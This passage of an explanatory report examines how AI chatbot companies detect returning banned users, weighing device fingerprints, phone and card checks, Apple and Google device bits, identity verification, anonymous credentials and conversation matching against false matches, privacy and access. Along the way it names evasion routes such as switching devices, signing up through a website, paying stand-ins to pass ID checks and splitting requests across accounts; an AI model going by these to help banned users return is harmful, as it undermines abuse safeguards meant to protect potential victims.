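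OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable worldwide table, though it reports some data on complaints in the EU. Online platforms in general reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years, according to European Commission figures in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. That figure includes removed posts as well as suspended accounts, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is three times as accurate.

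### A student with a school laptop

Suppose a school lends Nadia a laptop in September. In May, the previous borrower had used it to write threats with a chatbot, and the AI company banned him and put the laptop on its blocklist. The school wiped the laptop over the summer, but its screen and graphics hardware are the same, so when Nadia signs up for the chatbot, the company's system finds a match.

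The company should tell her immediately, on the screen and by e-mail, that it has paused her sign-up because her device resembles one that a banned account used before June. It should add that she may well be a different person, and give her a way to respond that doesn't require an account.

The company then needs evidence that Nadia isn't the previous borrower. An identity document may not be enough, because if the banned account was opened under a false name, proving that she is Nadia wouldn't rule out that she opened it. A loan record from the school would be more useful, because it would show that she didn't have the laptop in May. She could send it herself, so the company wouldn't have to tell the school about the earlier ban.

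A person with the power to overturn the match should then review the case. The reviewer might consider the loan record, the four-month gap and her school e-mail address. Because the earlier ban was for threats, the company could reasonably keep the sign-up on hold during the review, provided that took no more than a day or two. If the previous borrower had been banned for spam instead, the company could let her use the chatbot in the meantime, with a lower limit on messages.

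Human reviewers also mistakenly restore accounts that should stay banned. Jane Doe's complaint alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety team restored her alleged stalker's account a day after software deactivated it, Bloomberg Government reports. His chats allegedly named people he was targeting. For bans this serious, the company could require a second reviewer to approve any reinstatement.

If the reviewer believes Nadia, the company should delete the link between her account and the banned one. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, it must generally also tell anyone it shared the link with, such as a fraud-detection supplier. It should take the laptop off the blocklist, since the banned person no longer has it and the next borrower would face the same problem. If Nadia's laptop had only looked like his, the company could keep the blocklist entry but record an exception for her account, because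 it might otherwise flag her again the next time it compared devices.

Suppose the company had found the match in March, after Nadia had used the chatbot for six months. She would need her notes and conversations during the review. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may restrict what they can take depending on the violation. Such restrictions make sense for someone who obtained dangerous instructions, but they shouldn't apply to Nadia, because someone else committed the violation.

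### Giving reasons without helping evaders

Giving detailed reasons for a ban could help banned users avoid detection, as publishing the matching rules could. In *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a forum user who criticizes OpenAI's enforcement asks for clearer warnings, manual reviews and data exports, but concedes that OpenAI can't explain every signal because abusers would adapt. How much an explanation would help them depends on which details the company gives.

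| What the company discloses | How it helps an innocent person | What a returning banned user learns |
|---|---|---|
| It linked the account to a banned one | They needn't defend their own prompts | That it recognised them |
| The banned account used the device before June | They can show who had it then | Almost nothing |
| The link is a device, not a payment card | They can explain that it is shared or second-hand | To try another device |
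| Which attributes matched, and how closely | Hardly at all | What to spoof |

For an innocent person, the date and the type of link are the most useful details, and the technical details that would most help an evader are of very little use. The date could compromise a classmate's privacy, because Nadia might work out who had the laptop in May, so "before June" is safer than an exact day.

Disclosing the type of link could prompt banned users making a casual attempt to return to switch devices, but they might also discover that this works by trying a phone after the company refused their laptop. Keeping the link secret would mostly stop people who wouldn't think of that or bother to try it.

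The company could partly avoid this problem by asking everyone who appeals whether their device, payment card or network is shared, borrowed or second-hand. Nadia could then mention the school laptop without learning which signal had matched. A banned user could give the same answer, so the company would still need to ask for evidence, such as the laptop's loan record.

In the EU, a company that refused people by software alone might have to disclose the type of link it had found. If Article 22 of the GDPR applied, Nadia could ask which of her data the company had used, and the answer would have to mention her device. The Court of Justice also suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that it might be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is useful to someone with a poor credit score, but the same details about a fingerprint would show people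 how to evade the ban, so the company would have good grounds to ask that only a regulator or court see them.

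## Do other ways of recognising repeat misusers work better?

Some methods make fewer mistakes than device fingerprinting, but they are easier to evade or burden honest users more. Comparing them means looking at how often each method matches the wrong person, how often it misses a repeat misuser, how hard it is to evade, and how much privacy or access honest users lose.

### Phone numbers and payment cards

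A service can text a code to a new user's phone or ask for a payment card, then check whether a banned account used the same number. Two customers can't hold the same number at once, so this avoids false matches of the kind identical laptops cause. But relatives share cards, and phone companies reassign abandoned numbers. If a firm pays for 200 staff accounts with one card, banning the card over one employee's misuse would lock out the other 199.

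Card and phone checks can easily miss a banned person, who may have a second card or a work phone. Many free accounts have no card on file, and requiring one from everyone would shut out honest users who don't have a card.

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes how specialised suppliers now provide people who register accounts in bulk with the phone numbers, cards from outside China and matching billing addresses that Anthropic requires. The low price of resold access doesn't show how cheap these checks are to evade, because the sellers may also profit from substituting weaker models and selling their customers' conversations. A banned user returning alone doesn't need these suppliers if a friend will lend them a phone.

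A payment card is still useful alongside a device fingerprint, because strangers with the same laptop model rarely share a card. It helps less within a family, where the laptop and the card may both belong to a parent.

### Bits that Apple and Google keep for each phone

Apple and Google each let an app's developer store a few yes-or-no values for every device. Apple allows two, and its *DeviceCheck* documentation suggests using them to flag devices the developer has found to be fraudulent. Google allows three through device recall, which the Android Developers Blog (2025) listed as being in beta.

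Apple's *Accessing and modifying per-device data* describes the procedure. When someone signs up in an iPhone app, the app gets a token from the phone, a short-lived encrypted code that identifies the device to Apple. The app sends the token to the company's server, which forwards it to Apple. Apple replies with the two bits and the month the company last changed them. To record a ban, the company sends Apple a token from the same phone and an instruction to set one bit to "true". The next time anyone signs up in that app on that phone, Apple's reply includes "true".

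A fingerprint is a guess about which device this is, based on what it looks like. The bits avoid this guesswork because Apple looks up the record for that particular phone, and even identical iPhones have separate records. In the invented example of a million sign-ups, the bits would remove all the false matches caused by collisions (up to 9,940), but not the 500 caused by innocent people using a banned person's device. Browser updates wouldn't break the link either, so the service might recognise 80% of returning users instead of 60%. If everyone signed up through the app, it would then have 800 true matches and 500 false ones, a precision of 62%.

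The bits also remain after a user wipes the phone, because Apple and Google store them on their own servers. Guardsquare (2025), a vendor of app security tools, says Apple's bits remain when the user deletes the app, resets the device or switches accounts.

This is a problem for whoever buys the phone next. After the seller resets it and the buyer installs the chatbot's app, Apple still returns "true". A fingerprint might have changed enough by then to stop matching, but the bit doesn't change over time. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* advises developers to consider ignoring or resetting old values because people resell and refurbish devices. Google deletes the values three years after an app last read or changed them, so the three years start again every time the chatbot company checks the new owner's phone.

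Two or three bits can't identify the banned account. A company could use one for spam and another for threats, but if a banned man's sister appealed after being blocked on a phone they shared, the reviewer couldn't tell from the bits whose ban had caused the match. The month of the last change would narrow it down only to everyone banned around then. If the reviewer cleared the bit for her, her brother could use the phone to return as well. The lack of detail also protects users' privacy. Google never gives the developer a device identifier, and it forbids using device recall to fingerprint or track people.

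Google gives a company up to 14 days to set the bits with a token. If an investigation takes three weeks and the user has deleted the app by then, the company can't mark the phone unless the user reinstalls the app.

The easiest way around the bits is to use a browser. They depend on an installed app, so a person banned on an iPhone could sign up again through the chatbot's website on the same phone. The company could prevent this by accepting new accounts only through its apps, but that would exclude people without a suitable device. Google's version needs the Play Store and a licensed user account, which some Android phones don't have. An app also has to obtain a token from the phone, so the EU's consent rule probably applies here too.

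### Genuine devices and passkeys

Device attestation lets a server check that requests come from the real app, but it doesn't identify banned users. With Apple's App Attest, the phone creates a cryptographic key and Apple confirms that the key is valid. This makes it harder to send false device data from a modified app, but a banned person using the real app on an ordinary phone still passes. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* also warns that an attacker who modifies a phone's operating system might get around the restrictions.

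Okta, which sells passkey tools, recommends that AI companies require a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password, and Okta hasn't yet seen one used in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. That may be partly because few services require them. Okta concedes that passkeys won't stop a determined person from opening an account. They also don't help a service recognise a banned user who opens a new account, because a phone creates a separate passkey for each account and a website can't tell from the passkeys alone that they belong to the same phone.

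### Identity documents and selfies

In an identity check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. A match suggests that the document belongs to the user. The company can then check whether it has banned that person before, but only if it knows the identities of the people it has banned, and it often doesn't. If it never verified who owned the banned account, the owner can return and pass the check with their own passport.

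In the Tumbler Ridge case, an identity check on Van Rootselaar's second account would have given OpenAI her name, but OpenAI would have recognised her only if it had also known who owned the first account.

If a company holds the banned person's details, it can check new users' document numbers against them. No two people share a number, but someone who used a passport the first time may use a driving licence the second. A name and date of birth would link the two documents, though a few strangers share both. Comparing faces would also work across documents, but searching a long list of banned faces could flag many honest newcomers, as it does with device fingerprints.

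Still, identity checks have one large advantage over every method based on devices, because they can distinguish between people who use the same device. If a banned user shares his laptop with his sister or sells it to a stranger, a face or passport check can tell either of them apart from him.

### Anthropic's checks in 2026

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. A spokesperson said at the time that this applied to "a small number of cases" in which an account's activity looked fraudulent or abusive, according to Business Today (2026). In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported an explanation from Thariq Shihipar, who had also answered for the hidden check in Claude Code. He said the requirement applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had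 flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal instead of losing access.

Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes a wider use of identity checks. Users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Organisations being verified must give their legal name, address and registration number.

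According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July allows Anthropic to collect an image of a consumer account holder's identity document, the details on it (including its number and the date of birth), a photo or video of the face, and a facial geometry template. The template is a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces, and some laws treat it as biometric data. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes do not apply to Team, Enterprise or developer-platform accounts.

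An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example during an appeal, but says it doesn't keep copies. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. The help page doesn't mention comparing new users with people Anthropic has banned, so it isn't clear whether a banned person who verified one account could verify another.

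In October, some users reported that they had lost their accounts because of the verification check itself. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes people who lost access immediately after uploading Russian passports. One was a paying customer living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's list of supported regions is based on location and doesn't mention citizenship. Another user appealed unsuccessfully.

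Anthropic didn't comment, and the cause remains unconfirmed. A letter to the user in Georgia cited "a large number of signals" that he had violated the usage policy, so he may have lost his account for some reason other than his passport. Anthropic may also have treated a Russian passport as evidence that its holder was in Russia. If it did, people who had complied to keep their accounts lost them because of a document that doesn't show where they live.

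### Paying someone else to pass

Within weeks, Russian users could reportedly pay other people to verify accounts for them. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports that middlemen charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles and paid a small fee to the people they recruited, who were citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, some of them construction workers. The tabloid's only source is a Telegram channel, Baza. Antipov's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026) describes Chinese sellers who also look for real people, and who use synthetic documents as well.

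Qian had described such recruitment in May, drawing on informal conversations and desk research. Agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people willing to complete the checks in person. She compares this with the black market around Worldcoin, which scans irises to prove that each user is a different human. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on that market for under $30.

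Some sellers offer already-verified accounts for other services. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler offering TikTok accounts that met China's real-name rules. For Claude, the reports show that people advertise verification, but not how many accounts they have verified, how long those accounts last or whether any buyers are banned users. Most of the Russian and Chinese demand probably comes from people who live where Claude isn't available.

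A market like this weakens an identity check because the banned person gets in under a name with no ban attached, and if the company later bans the account, the ban falls on the construction worker. Qian points out that others can reuse the worker's face and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts.

But buying a stranger's identity is more trouble than borrowing a phone, and the buyer may get nothing for the money. Okta describes a seller who charged $40 for an account he claimed to have created himself at an AI video company. The promised paid membership was fake, and a criminal forum had already banned him for cheating customers. The trouble and the risk of being cheated might well deter a student banned for spam, but they might not deter someone planning an attack.

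### People without documents, and people who want to stay anonymous

Identity checks shut out people who can't produce the right document. Anthropic accepts only an original, physical government ID that has a photo, is undamaged and is in date. It rejects student cards, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs. A refugee with temporary papers could fail the check, and so could someone whose only passport had expired.

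These checks also end anonymous use. People ask chatbots about illnesses, abusive partners and politics, and some of them would stop if they had to link their passport to their chats. Those who comply take a lasting risk, because they can't change their face if a scan of it leaks. The Next Web reports that a security incident exposed about 2,500 files connected with Persona, though it isn't clear how sensitive they were. Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped it after users objected.

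Refusing verification may not be a real option either. Tanya Chib, a tech lawyer quoted by PPC Land, notes that Anthropic's policy describes verification as a choice but doesn't explain what happens to people who decline. Techzine suggests the consequences could range from extra safety filters to a complete block.

The main reply to this objection is that an identity check lets a wrongly matched person prove the error with a document that most people already have. On this view, the check should be compared with refusing the person outright. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* similarly describes Anthropic's checks as part of an enhanced appeals process.

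The reply is strong when the company knows whom it banned. If the previous borrower of Nadia's school laptop had verified his account, her passport would settle her case in minutes. Otherwise she would still need a loan record from the school. For a passport to work every time, the company would have to verify every user before it had any reason to ban them.

Identity checks exclude far fewer people if the company asks only flagged newcomers for a document. Suppose 5% of honest newcomers can't provide an acceptable one. In the invented example, checking only those whom the fingerprint flagged would shut out about 500 of the 9,940 honest newcomers affected, far fewer than refusing them all. Checking all 999,000 honest newcomers would shut out about 50,000. A company that cares about access therefore has a good reason to limit identity checks to flagged accounts and to accept other evidence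 from people who have no passport.

### One account per person, without a name

An anonymous credential lets someone prove a fact about themselves, such as "I haven't opened an account here before", without revealing who they are. Privacy Pass, an internet standard from 2024, is a simple example. Websites can use it to spare visitors a CAPTCHA, but the same cryptography could limit accounts. It needs an issuer separate from the AI company, perhaps a bank or a government office. One version uses a blind signature, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large number n:

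1. The user's phone picks a random token t and computes m, a hash of it. It disguises m by multiplying it by rᵉ, where r is another random number and e is part of the issuer's public key.
2. The user shows the issuer a passport. The issuer checks that this person hasn't already had a token, then signs the disguised number with its secret key d. The result is (m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r.
3. The phone divides by r. This leaves mᵈ, a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
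4. At sign-up, the phone sends t and mᵈ to the AI company. The company checks that (mᵈ)ᵉ = m and that nobody has used t before.

If the issuer gives each person one token for this AI company, each person can open one account. The issuer knows who received a token but not which account it opened, and the company doesn't know who opened the account. Comparing their token records wouldn't link the person to the account, but the timing might if someone used a token a minute after collecting it.

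Giving each person one token would enforce bans by itself if the issuer never replaced tokens, because a banned person has already used theirs. But honest people lose their phones, or delete an account and want another a year later, so the issuer has to replace tokens. It can't tell which people asking for a replacement are banned, because it doesn't know whose account is whose. The company can't tell either, because a new token has no connection with the old one.

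Applying a ban to a person's later accounts therefore requires another mechanism, such as a fixed pseudonym. The credential contains a lifelong secret k, and the phone computes P = F(k, name of the service), where F is a function that nobody can reverse. The phone also proves that it used the real k, without revealing it. A person always has the same P at one AI company and an unrelated P at every other service, so the company can put P on a blocklist. But this also lets the company link all the accounts that a person ever opens there.

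A more private design keeps even those accounts separate. The user's phone proves that its secret didn't produce any entry on the blocklist, and the company learns only that the proof is valid. In the simplest versions, the phone has to do some computation for every entry, which would be slow if the list held millions of bans.

Either mechanism would let Nadia use her school laptop, because the ban would apply to the previous borrower rather than the machine. Neither would help someone without documents if the issuer required them. A construction worker could also sell the use of his credential as easily as he could sell a selfie. And a company that banned someone for planning violence would have no name to give the police.

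### Recognising what people write

A service can also look for returning users by comparing conversations. Software can turn an account's text into a list of numbers, u, that represents its subjects and wording, and compare u with the list v from a banned account. A common measure is the cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and close to 0 when they have little in common.

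This works best on automated misuse. Qian describes how Clio, a system Anthropic uses to find patterns across conversations, exposed a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce search-engine spam. Sign-ups can reveal patterns too. Okta found more than 105,000 apparently automated attempts to register with an AI video company over three years, from only 251 IP addresses. A spammer could avoid detection by varying every prompt and connection, but that takes effort.

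Matching users by what they submit is much less reliable for individuals. Thirty students who paste in the same chemistry assignment will look alike, and if one were banned, the other 29 could match. A banned person who changes the subject may not match at all. The Wikipedia researchers had each user's edits to compare and still had trouble distinguishing returning users from honest newcomers.

Behavioural matching also starts late, because a new account has no conversations to compare. Once there is enough text, the company can often judge the account on that text alone. A reviewer who read some of the prompts that ChatGPT refused to answer for Van Rootselaar might have been worried without knowing about an earlier ban. Linking the accounts matters most when the new conversations are ambiguous, such as when someone banned for threatening a school asks about a school's timetable.

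Recognising repeat misusers by their conversations intrudes heavily on privacy, because the company has to analyse honest users' conversations and keep some of what banned users wrote. PPC Land reports that Anthropic separates the text of flagged conversations from user IDs but can reconnect them to enforce its rules.

Unlike device matching, comparing prompts is possible even when they arrive through an API and the company never sees the device. Resellers make this less reliable by mixing many customers' prompts in one account. Qian adds that someone could split a dangerous request across several accounts so that each part looked harmless.

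### The methods side by side

| Method | False matches | Missed matches | Cost of evasion | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device fingerprint | Identical, shared and resold devices | Updates, privacy browsers, new devices | Low with a second device | Hidden collection from everyone |
| Phone number | Shared and reassigned numbers | Any new number | Low | Excludes people without a phone |
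| Payment card | Family and company cards | A second card, free accounts | Low to moderate | Excludes people without a card |
| Bits kept by Apple or Google | Shared and resold devices | Websites, new devices | Low if the website accepts sign-ups | Little data, but needs a supported device |
| Identity document and selfie | Few, unless the company searches by face | Banned people it never identified, stand-ins | Moderate | Ends anonymity, excludes people without documents |
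| Anonymous credential with a fixed pseudonym | Very few | Stand-ins, people with two credentials | Moderate | Anonymous to the AI company, but the issuer may require documents |
| Similar behaviour or conversations | People with the same task or interests | New subjects, accounts with little text | Low for one person, higher for bulk spam | Analysis of private conversations |
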